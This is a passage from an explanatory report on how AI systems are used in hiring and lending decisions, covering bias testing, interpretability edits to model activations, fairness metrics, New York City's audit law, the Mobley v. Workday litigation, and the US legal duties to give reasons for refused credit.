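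Saving the random settings would let the employer reproduce the rejection exactly, but wouldn't make it any less arbitrary. Averaging 20 scores and applying a fixed threshold would be better because chance would matter much less, but none of the model's 20 paragraphs of reasons would explain the average.

Random variation also complicates the name test. If a model would shortlist someone half the time whatever their name, two runs will disagree 50% of the time, so a single changed decision is weak evidence that the name mattered. Researchers compare the number of changes in each direction, which should be about equal if the name has no effect. If changing the names on 1,000 CVs turns 60 rejections into interviews and 20 interviews into rejections, the result is a net gain of 40 interviews, or 4 percentage points.

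That imbalance is good evidence that names matter, but it doesn't show which of the 60 candidates benefited from the change of name and which were just lucky. Likewise, some of the decisions on the 63 CVs that Karvonen and Marks examined may have changed by chance, in which case the reasoning didn't omit any influence of race or gender. The overall gap in interview rates shows that chance can't account for all the changes.

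### Better evidence than the model's own account

The deployer can test whether a particular factor affected one person's result by running that person's file many times with the factor and many times without it. If Sam's chance of an interview is 40% under one name and 41% under another, the name probably made little difference. If the second figure is 60%, Sam has strong evidence of a problem. The test doesn't require access to the model's inner workings, so an outsider with enough what-if access could run it too. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) uses a related method to estimate how much weight a model implicitly gives to candidates' characteristics.

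Repeated tests can only detect factors that somebody thinks to test, and changing only one thing in a text is hard. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their proposed factors because the rewritten applications might have changed something else too. When they planted hidden biases in a model to check their method, the method found 85% of them. They also cite research showing that LLMs can't reliably identify the smallest change that would have led to a different decision, so asking the LLM what would have changed its decision is a poor substitute for testing.

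Researchers can also look inside the model. As an LLM processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called *activations*. Karvonen and Marks averaged these for text signalling Black and White people, and used the difference to find a direction, *u*, that tracks race. They did the same for gender. They then adjusted the activations, *v*, so that every CV had the same neutral value, *b*, along each direction:

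v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The term v·u measures how far the activations lie along the direction. If the averages for the two groups are 4 and 2, *b* is the midpoint, 3, and the formula sets this value to 3 for every CV. In the four open models edited this way, differences in interview rates stayed below 2.5 percentage points. The edit also worked when a CV signalled race only through membership of a college's alumni network, which removing names wouldn't hide. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

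This seems a promising way to reduce a known bias, and it was more dependable than instructions in the prompt. But it requires access to the model's internals, which an employer renting a commercial system usually won't have. Karvonen and Marks also tested only two racial groups and two genders. The method doesn't explain why any particular applicant was rejected. Reading activations without editing them provides even weaker evidence, because information can be present without affecting the result. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of mortgage decisions for applicants with Black and White names, found bias inside a model whose decisions looked fair.

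The most useful way to give individuals reasons is to have the LLM supply inputs to the decision instead of making it. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), an LLM answers ten yes/no questions about each case, and logistic regression combines the answers. In the credit version, one question is whether the applicant is using more than 40% of their available revolving credit. A credit officer can check each answer against the credit report, and the regression weights show how much each answer counted. When the LLM judged the same applicants directly, it did no better than chance and labelled 81% of them risky, although the true share was half.

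A lender whose data are already numerical could answer most such questions with ordinary software. The approach is more useful in hiring, where the relevant facts have to be extracted from text. An employer could have an LLM record whether a CV shows experience with databases, testing and web services, and then shortlist everyone who has at least two of the three. The rule is easy to follow, so any dispute would be about the recorded facts or whether the rule is sensible.

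The recorded facts can be wrong. When Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications from CVs, the models detected between 26% and 87% of the removals. Better methods may help. In a test on artificial cover letters, the method in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) recovered all 16 characteristics that the researchers had built in, while an LLM working directly recovered 13. A name could also influence the extraction, so employers should run name tests on each recorded fact and have a person check any fact that changes between runs.

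As with Maria's debt ratio, showing candidates the recorded facts would help them catch mistakes. Sam could disprove "no database experience" by pointing to a line in the CV, which is much easier than disputing a paragraph about overall fit.

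## Why unexplained decisions make fairness hard to check

Suppose an employer's screening software picks 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A for interview, and 350 of 1,000 from group B. The acceptance rates are 50% and 35%, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.70. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rough guideline that US agencies have long used in employment cases, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination. Group B would need 50 more acceptances to reach 0.80.

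Suppose the employer gives each of the 1,150 rejected applicants a true reason, such as a gap in employment or a missing qualification. No applicant could detect the disparity from their own notice, because it contains nothing about anybody else. Even someone who collected all 1,150 notices couldn't work out the two rates without knowing which group each person belonged to and how many people had succeeded. The adverse action notices that American lenders send when they refuse credit also contain nothing about other applicants, so a recipient couldn't detect a disparity from one of those either.

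### What the ratio does and doesn't measure

The ratio of 0.70 is called the *disparate impact ratio*. Subtracting the rates instead of dividing them gives the *statistical parity difference*, here −15 percentage points. Neither figure shows whether the software turned away good candidates.

Suppose 500 people in group A would do the job well and the software accepts 400 of them, or 80%. In group B, it accepts 280 such people. If group B has 350 people who would do the job well, its rate is also 80%, but if it has 500, its rate is 56%. The *equal opportunity difference*, which is group B's rate minus group A's, is zero in the first case and −24 points in the second. The employer's records look the same in both cases because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed.

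The ratio is harder to interpret when there are few applicants. An employer that accepts 10 of 20 applicants from one group and 7 of 20 from the other also has a ratio of 0.70, but a difference of three people could easily be due to chance.

For these reasons, a low ratio can support a legal claim but doesn't settle it. A rule has a *disparate impact* when it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The US Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company hadn't shown that they measured ability to do the work. An employer can defend a requirement by showing that the job calls for it. The challenger can still win by showing that another method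 would have served the employer as well with less disparity.

### Proxies

A model can produce the gap between groups A and B without any information about who belongs to which. Suppose 20% of group A and 60% of group B have a gap in their employment history:

| | Group A applicants | Accepted | Group B applicants | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No employment gap | 800 | 460 | 400 | 230 |
| Employment gap | 200 | 40 | 600 | 120 |
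| **Total** | **1,000** | **500** | **1,000** | **350** |

In both groups, the software accepts 57.5% of applicants without an employment gap and 20% of applicants with one. The employer can truthfully tell every rejected applicant that group membership played no part. But 75% of the applicants with an employment gap come from group B, so the gap works as a proxy for group membership.

Proxies like this one are at issue in a lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software. One applicant suing the company has asthma and has survived cancer. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, the complaint alleges that hiring tools can infer health conditions from employment gaps and medical leave. Another applicant's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race.

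Deleting race or age from the inputs leaves the proxies for them in place. Deleting the proxies is difficult because several weak ones can add up to a strong one. A model trained without employment gaps might recover much of the same information from job dates and total years of experience. Some proxies are also relevant to the work. Experience, for example, is correlated with age, but it often makes people better at their jobs.

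*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* includes a test on American census records in which an income above $50,000 stood in for a job offer. A model trained on these records accepted women at 0.078 times the rate of men. Reversing every decision that had depended directly on sex, race or age raised the ratio to 0.449, still far below the 0.80 threshold. The remaining disparity came through features such as education and working hours. Removing the direct effect of protected traits can therefore leave a large disparity, though it may not be unlawful, since an employer might be able to justify using education.

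Removing those traits from an organisation's records also makes the ratio impossible to calculate. American lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, with exceptions mainly for home loans. People who check other kinds of lending therefore estimate race from surnames and addresses, which introduces errors.

### What a proper check requires

Individual explanations can look innocent even when a model is biased, so a full check needs four other things:

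- the decision on every applicant, including the successful ones;
- each applicant's protected traits, or a reasonable estimate of them;
- the ability to run the model on altered applications, to find out which features cause a disparity;
- a search for other models that predict about as well with less disparity.

Lawyers call a model found by such a search a *less discriminatory alternative*. The search often has a good chance of finding one because many different models tend to predict about equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect. Suppose the employer's developer trains a second model that is as accurate as the first and also accepts 850 people, but takes 465 from group A and 385 from group B. The ratio rises to 0.83. At least 35 people in group A lose an interview they would have had under the first model, and they may object. But if the models are equally accurate, the employer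 has no obvious reason to prefer the one that favoured them.

The search can mislead a careless developer. If one model out of a thousand shows the smallest disparity on the test data, it probably did so partly by chance, so the developer should test it again on new applicants. People also disagree about how much accuracy a deployer should give up to reduce disparities. The online lender Upstart let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model between 2020 and 2024 under an agreement with two advocacy groups. The firm identified alternative models that would have reduced the disparity in approvals for Black applicants, but the monitoring ended before it and Upstart could agree on whether those models predicted well enough.

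### Who can obtain the evidence

People who want to check a system have very different access to it:

| | Decisions on all applicants | Protected traits | Running the model | Searching for alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Own decision only | Own traits only | Rarely | No |
| Auditor hired by the deployer or developer | Whatever the client supplies | If the client recorded or estimated them | If the client agrees | Only with training data as well |
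| Regulator with inspection powers | Can usually demand them | Recorded for home loans, mostly estimated for other credit | Can usually demand it | Possible with enough expert staff |
| Litigant | If a court orders it | Only if somebody recorded them | Often disputed | Needs experts and training data |

An auditor who has only decisions and group labels can calculate the ratio of the groups' selection rates but can't find its cause. An auditor who can also change inputs and see the new scores can test whether employment gaps lower them. Searching for alternative models requires the most access, because the auditor has to train new models on the same past cases. Uninvited outside researchers usually get none of this access and depend on what the company publishes.

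Applicants may eventually get somewhat more information. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, another American lawsuit, argue that a developer's scores are consumer reports, which people would have a right to see. But applicants who saw their own scores still wouldn't know how others fared.

Regulators come closest to having all the information needed to check for fairness, but they need a reason to investigate. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to end inquiries into disparate impact, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. That leaves more of the checking to published audits and private lawsuits, and neither has worked well yet.

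### Published audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws to require independent bias audits of hiring software. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, employers that use automated tools to assess city residents must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary of it on their websites and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The city enacted the law in 2021 and has enforced it since July 2023. Fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

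Auditors calculate acceptance rates and disparate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. They don't have to cover age or disability, so an employer could comply with the law while its software screened out older people. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.50 can publish it and keep using the tool, although the published figure might help someone sue.

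*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that uses no covered tool has nothing to publish. City rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs every other criterion or can override a human's conclusion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool qualifies. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and outsiders can't easily check. Employers with poor ratios also have the most to lose by publishing, so the published audits probably give too favourable a picture.

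The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called this enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 potential violations at 32 companies, while the department had found one. The comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), added that the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. This is a serious weakness in a law based on disclosure, because the employers that most need checking are the hardest to find.

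Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper and RiskTemplate both predicted tougher enforcement in 2026. In late November 2026, Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* still cited the December 2025 audit as evidence of how the city enforces the law.

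### Auditing one decision at a time

A published ratio can't identify which applicants lost out. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* proposes finding them by scoring every application twice:

shift = score as submitted − score with protected traits and proxies set to the favoured group's values

If a rejected candidate would have passed with the second score, the auditor counts the candidate as harmed and sends the decision to a human reviewer. The auditor needs to run the model only twice per applicant and doesn't need access to the model's inner workings.

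In the test on census records, 0.90% of decisions were harmful. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of the harmful ones, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership. The paper presents this as a large saving in reviewers' time, but the comparison isn't very informative because an auditor who has scored everyone twice already knows exactly which rejections would change and could send only those to the reviewers.

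More importantly, the test was easy because the model received sex, race and whether a person was over 40 as direct inputs, so the auditor knew what to change. A CV given to hiring software may reveal the same information through a college name or a set of dates, and the audit misses any proxy that nobody lists. The paper's author also trained the audited models and had no data from real hiring.

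The explanations that come with the audit are less reliable than the scores. In one worked case, a candidate scored 28.1 as submitted and 66.3 after the changes, a difference of about 38 points. The explanation attributed 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race, a total of about 21.5. These figures come from a simpler model that imitates the real one, and here they leave out over 40% of the effect. A reviewer could still treat the two scores as good evidence that the listed traits changed the result.

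### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit can, in principle, force a company to hand over evidence it would never publish. In a closely watched hiring case, Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. Some rejections arrived within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting.

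Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the case continue on the basis of disparate impact. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard for that approval as a low bar. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

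The court issued three notable orders in 2026. The first, on 6 March, dismissed some newly added claims but let the plaintiffs revise them. Bussing wrote in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that this order changed little.

The order of 29 May matters most for anyone trying to check a system. The plaintiffs had asked for the data from Workday's own bias tests and for records of the people who had applied to its customers. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests. Attorney-client privilege protected the test data because Workday's lawyers had selected it for the purpose of legal advice. Beeler held that Workday didn't waive the privilege by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet.

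The applicant records were unavailable for a different reason. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that under Workday's standard contract, each customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its own data. Judge Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand, but some employers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. She encouraged the two sides to work out a solution. She also ordered Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce and documents it had prepared as a federal contractor, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

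Privilege has a sensible purpose, since companies might test less if every bad result became evidence against them. But this ruling allows a developer to tell customers that it tests for bias while withholding the results from the people its software assessed. Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm that advises employers, recommend that companies put lawyers in charge of bias testing for this reason. The judge took into account that Workday hadn't given the data to a regulator, so a law requiring companies to publish or file their audits would probably make such results harder to withhold.

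On 22 June, Lin let the plaintiffs pursue claims under California's employment discrimination law even for people who lived and applied outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she accepted, for now, the allegation that Workday designed and ran the tools from California. She also held that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable. She let the claim about health proxies proceed. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and struck out the theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools on its own applicants. Both went beyond the changes she had allowed the plaintiffs to make.

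In September the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent much larger classes of applicants, covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group into individual cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says its customers make the decisions and choose whether to turn on the three features in dispute. The company also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 people.

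Some of these arguments depend on the missing evidence. Workday objects that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, but the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. The comparison would be useful if it used acceptance rates by age. Without them, it proves little for either side, because most applications fail regardless of employer. According to the plaintiffs, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications.

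Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anybody.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact in credit

In lending, the dispute is about whether disparate impact is unlawful at all. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate, and federal rules called Regulation B set out the details. From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB, which now writes these rules, removed that statement in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July 2026. The new text states that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026).

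In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the law. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes on employment, age discrimination and housing. In the 2015 housing case, it explained that such claims are available when a statute's text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to people's state of mind, and when the claims fit the statute's purpose. ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other traits, and the CFPB finds no language about consequences there or anywhere else in the Act.

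Opponents answer that Congress made its intention unusually clear. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. Some opponents also argue that ECOA's wording resembles language the Supreme Court has accepted in other laws. The CFPB replies that a committee report can't make up for what the law's text lacks. The agency received about 64,500 comments on the change, most of them opposed.

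The CFPB also argued that the effects test could defeat the purpose of the law, because lenders worried about liability might consider race when designing their policies or avoid new methods whose effects they couldn't predict. The concern about race has some basis, since nobody can look for a less discriminatory alternative without data on race. But a lender can use that data to compare finished models without using it as an input to any of them. The CFPB's opponents think the timing is especially bad because complex models make unintended disparities harder to spot.

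It is still illegal for lenders to discriminate on purpose, and commenters who supported the rule said this includes deliberately using a proxy. But intent is hard to prove when nobody chose the pattern a model learned from past data. The rule also gives lenders less reason to calculate disparities, although nobody else is as well placed to do so. Home loans are partly an exception, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision still allows disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

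The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB on 27 May 2026. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, help companies test models for discrimination, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome as well as expertise. The plaintiffs say the rule contradicts ECOA and, according to Orrick (2026), that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and skipped a required consultation on small businesses. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the two sides will finish their written arguments on 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal, perhaps as far as the Supreme Court. Until a court sets the rule aside, lenders can rely on it, and ECOA generally protects those who follow a CFPB rule in good faith even if a court later strikes it down.

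State law now matters more as a result. According to Law360, New York and New Jersey have moved in the opposite direction to the federal government. New York's change concerns employment, but the rules New Jersey adopted in December 2025 apply disparate impact to credit too. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general used the state's consumer protection law to reach a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, after alleging that it had failed to test its model for disparate impact. One of the model's features was the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. An applicant with a clean credit record could have been refused without knowing that the lender was also judging them by how their college's former students had repaid their loans.

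## The duty to give reasons for refused credit in the United States

Two federal laws determine what an American lender must tell an applicant it refuses. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), best known for banning discrimination, also requires lenders to give their reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires anyone who relies on a credit report to disclose that fact, along with any credit score they used. Lenders often put both disclosures in one adverse action notice, so applicants can easily mistake one for the other.

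### What Congress wanted

FCRA came first, in 1970, when Congress was worried about inaccurate files that people couldn't see. According to the notes to § 1681m of the U.S. Code, a company that refused someone credit, insurance or a job because of a consumer report originally only had to tell them so and name the agency that supplied the report. Congress expanded this duty in 1996 and added credit scores to it in 2010.

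ECOA followed in 1974 and at first prohibited only discrimination based on sex or marital status. The historical notes to the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* show that Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, when it also extended the ban to race, religion, national origin and age. In a report that year, a Senate committee wrote that the duty was meant to discourage lenders from discriminating, show rejected applicants what was wrong with their credit, and let people correct a lender that had relied on false information. The committee thought it would help applicants to learn, for example, that they had not lived in the area long enough.

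Congress therefore expected one brief statement to support both recourse and contestation.

### Reasons under ECOA

A lender must explain any *adverse action*. This includes refusing or withdrawing credit, changing the terms of an existing account, and declining to offer roughly the amount and terms requested. It doesn't include refusing more credit to a customer who is behind on payments.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B that covers notices, sets the timetable:

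1. The lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision.
2. A refusal must be in writing and must include either the specific reasons or a statement that the applicant can ask for them.
3. An applicant who has to ask must do so within 60 days.
4. The lender then has 30 days to reply.

Even an applicant who asks for the reasons immediately after being refused may not learn them until 60 days after applying. Lenders that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give the whole notice orally. Businesses with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they request them in writing.

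If the lender offers a smaller or more expensive loan than the applicant requested, it must give reasons only if the applicant doesn't accept the offer within 90 days. An applicant who accepts may therefore never learn why the lender turned down the original request.

Lenders must give the "principal" reasons for a refusal. The regulation doesn't set a number. According to the official commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help, but lenders may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Both instructions are easy to follow with a ten-feature scorecard, but they are harder to reconcile when a model has hundreds of features and a refusal results from many small effects.

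If a human and a model both take part in the decision, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. Suppose Maria's score had been high enough, but a loan officer then refused her because she had just changed jobs. The lender would have to cite her job change as the reason, not the weakest items in her score. If her score had fallen in a middle band and the officer had refused her after a further review, the reasons would have to cover both stages.

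### Scores and reports under FCRA

FCRA's duty applies to "any person" who takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report, so it also covers landlords, insurers and employers. In a credit case, the lender must disclose:

- the credit score it used, the range of possible scores and the date of the score;
- the *key factors* that lowered the score, in order of importance;
- the name and contact details of the agency that supplied the report, and a statement that the agency didn't make the decision;
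- the applicant's right to a free copy of the report within 60 days, and to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete.

The U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* limits a notice to four key factors, but the number of recent inquiries doesn't count towards the limit, so a notice can list five.

An applicant's rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a refusal based on rent records. If the records came from a consumer reporting agency, the lender must name the agency, and the applicant can get a copy and dispute it. If the lender called the landlord, it has to disclose only the "nature of the information", and only if the applicant asks in writing. If the applicant supplied the records, the FCRA requires no notice about them. The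 Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to give reasons for the refusal in all three cases.

### Why one disclosure can't replace the other

| | ECOA | FCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must send it | Lenders | Anyone who acts on a consumer report |
| What it explains | The lender's decision | The credit score the lender used |
| Deadline | Usually 30 days after a complete application | No fixed number of days |
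| What it helps the applicant do | Understand the refusal | Find and dispute errors in the report |
| Whether the applicant can sue over a bad notice | Yes | No, according to most courts |

Suppose a borrower has a good credit score, but the lender refuses her because the repayments would take up too much of her income. Credit bureau files don't normally include income, so the key factors in her score can't include it either. They might be a short credit history and two recent inquiries, which kept her score from being even higher but had little to do with the refusal. With only that list, she might spend a year improving the wrong things. The CFPB's commentary therefore states that a lender doesn't satisfy ECOA by disclosing the key factors, or by telling an applicant that it used a credit report. If the lender refused her because the report showed missed payments, it must give the missed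 payments as the reason.

Maria needs both the ECOA statement and the FCRA disclosure to find the stranger's loan in her file. The standard ECOA reason "excessive obligations in relation to income" shows that she should check her debts, and the FCRA disclosure identifies the bureau she can ask for the report. Neither has to include the debt ratio of 40% that the lender used, so she must work out for herself that something in the report is wrong.

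The laws also differ in who can enforce them. Refused applicants can sue lenders under ECOA. In one early case, described in an opinion by appeals judge Tate, a couple sought damages from Pico Credit Corporation under the rule on written reasons. FCRA lets people sue over many violations, but a 2003 amendment leaves enforcement of "this section" to government agencies. Most courts have read those words as covering all the notice duties in § 1681m. An applicant who never receives the name of the bureau therefore usually cannot sue and must rely on a regulator to act.

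### What counts as a specific reason

Under Regulation B, a lender can't explain a refusal just by telling applicants that they failed to meet its internal standards or didn't score enough points.

The CFPB also publishes sample notices with lists of common reasons, which many lenders use. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* warns lenders against ticking whichever reason is closest. For example, a lender that considers references only from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Otherwise, an applicant with excellent references from finance companies could waste time collecting more of them.

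The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which the agency has since withdrawn, applied the same principle to newer kinds of data. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be inadequate, even if the lender thought that the profession predicted income. The applicant might already earn plenty, and would have no way of knowing that their profession had counted against them. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The lender would need to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought.

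For the shopping example, the circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit limits for using their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs. A precise reason would have let those customers object to the practice itself, whereas "purchasing history" would not have told them which purchases had counted against them.

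### What the notice can leave out

A lender has to name the factor but doesn't have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant. The commentary allows lenders to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", which leaves out the detail that made the Senate committee's example useful. Applicants may guess that detail wrongly, as the simulated borrower with the 24-year-old credit file probably would.

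A lender must disclose the factor behind a refusal even if its connection with repayment is unclear to the applicant. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. This is better than letting the lender substitute a more plausible reason, but the applicant still doesn't learn whether the car was too old or too new, what age the lender recorded, what age would have been acceptable, or whether the factor predicts repayment.

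Notices would be much more useful, and only a few words longer, if lenders had to state the recorded value of each factor they cite and the direction of its effect. A lender can usually find both by looking at the file and running the model again. There is a reasonable case for not also requiring lenders to explain why a factor matters, because a model may have found only a correlation, and a lender forced to give a cause might invent one.

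Colorado will introduce a similar requirement on 1 January 2027, Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). Banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. Maria would then see the 40% figure. The state has also adopted rules that extend its definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

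### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders still owe specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported that lenders couldn't use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that this applied even if the lender didn't understand the model. A footnote in the circular added that lenders relying on explanations produced after the fact had to be able to check that those explanations were accurate, which might be impossible for less interpretable models.

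The CFPB then issued Circular 2023-03 in September 2023, which gave the examples about professions and shopping. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that it withdrew both circulars and dozens of other documents on 12 May 2025. The agency also withdrew a 2022 opinion that the duty to give reasons covers existing accounts as well as new applications.

The withdrawals didn't change the underlying duties. Circular 2023-03 itself described the circulars as statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. These rules remain in force:

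- ECOA entitles applicants to the specific reasons for adverse action, with no exception for complex models. Its definition of adverse action still includes changes to existing accounts.
- Regulation B requires the principal reasons and rejects "you didn't score enough points".
- The official commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The instructions for the sample notices still tell lenders not to tick the closest reason.

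One of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's sample notices for credit scoring lists "type of occupation" as a reason for refusing credit, so a lender that refuses people on this ground can use that wording.

The more serious loss is the footnote in Circular 2022-03, which dealt directly with the problem that methods such as SHAP and LIME can give a misleading account of a model. The commentary requires accuracy but sets no test for it. The two methods it describes for choosing reasons compare the points an applicant scored on each factor, which works for a scorecard but gives much less guidance to a lender whose model combines hundreds of decision trees, or to an applicant who wants to argue that such a lender's reasons are wrong.

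The CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B did not change the notice rules. The law firm Steptoe and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* list the same three main changes, which concern disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The regulation's commentary kept its requirements on giving reasons for refusals after the rule took effect in July.

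*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade column, suggests that the CFPB has also reissued its guidance. It describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 on complex algorithms, but the description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the column may have confused the two. Lenders would have to give specific reasons whether or not the CFPB reissued the guidance.

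### Evidence on how well notices work

In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court ruled that a lender's notice was too vague. The notice told a man who wanted to finance a car that his credit references were insufficient. This phrase closely resembled one on the government's own sample notice, so lenders couldn't assume that copying the form would protect them.

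A notice can also give a specific reason that is false. In November 2023 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million after finding that employees had refused credit cards to people they identified as Armenian American, often by their surnames, and had given them false reasons. Although humans made these decisions, any system of notices has the same weakness, because a false reason can look ordinary and an applicant can't disprove it without evidence from inside the bank. Congress had hoped the duty to explain would stop discrimination. It didn't in this case, but the false reasons were a second violation that the CFPB could punish.

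Regulators' examinations are better suited to checking algorithms because examiners can compare a notice with the model behind it. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had told some lenders with complex credit models to test how they chose the reasons given in their notices. This suggests that the lenders had been sending notices without enough evidence that the reasons were right, but it doesn't show how many reasons were wrong. Such findings have since become harder to consult. *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency removed more than a decade of guidance and public records from its website.

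State attorneys general can still enforce federal consumer financial law, and banking regulators still supervise the lenders in their charge. Steptoe expects the risk for lenders to shift towards state enforcement and private lawsuits. Massachusetts, for example, reached a settlement with the student lender Earnest. If the default rate at an applicant's college was a principal reason for a refusal, ECOA required Earnest to name it. "Education" would probably have been too vague, and an applicant who read it might have thought that the problem was their grades.

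The best related evidence on whether people act on what they read comes from a field experiment by Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman on more than 400,000 student loan borrowers in the United States. Some received regular emails reminding them that they could view their FICO score. These borrowers became slightly less likely to fall behind on payments, and their average score rose by less than one point.

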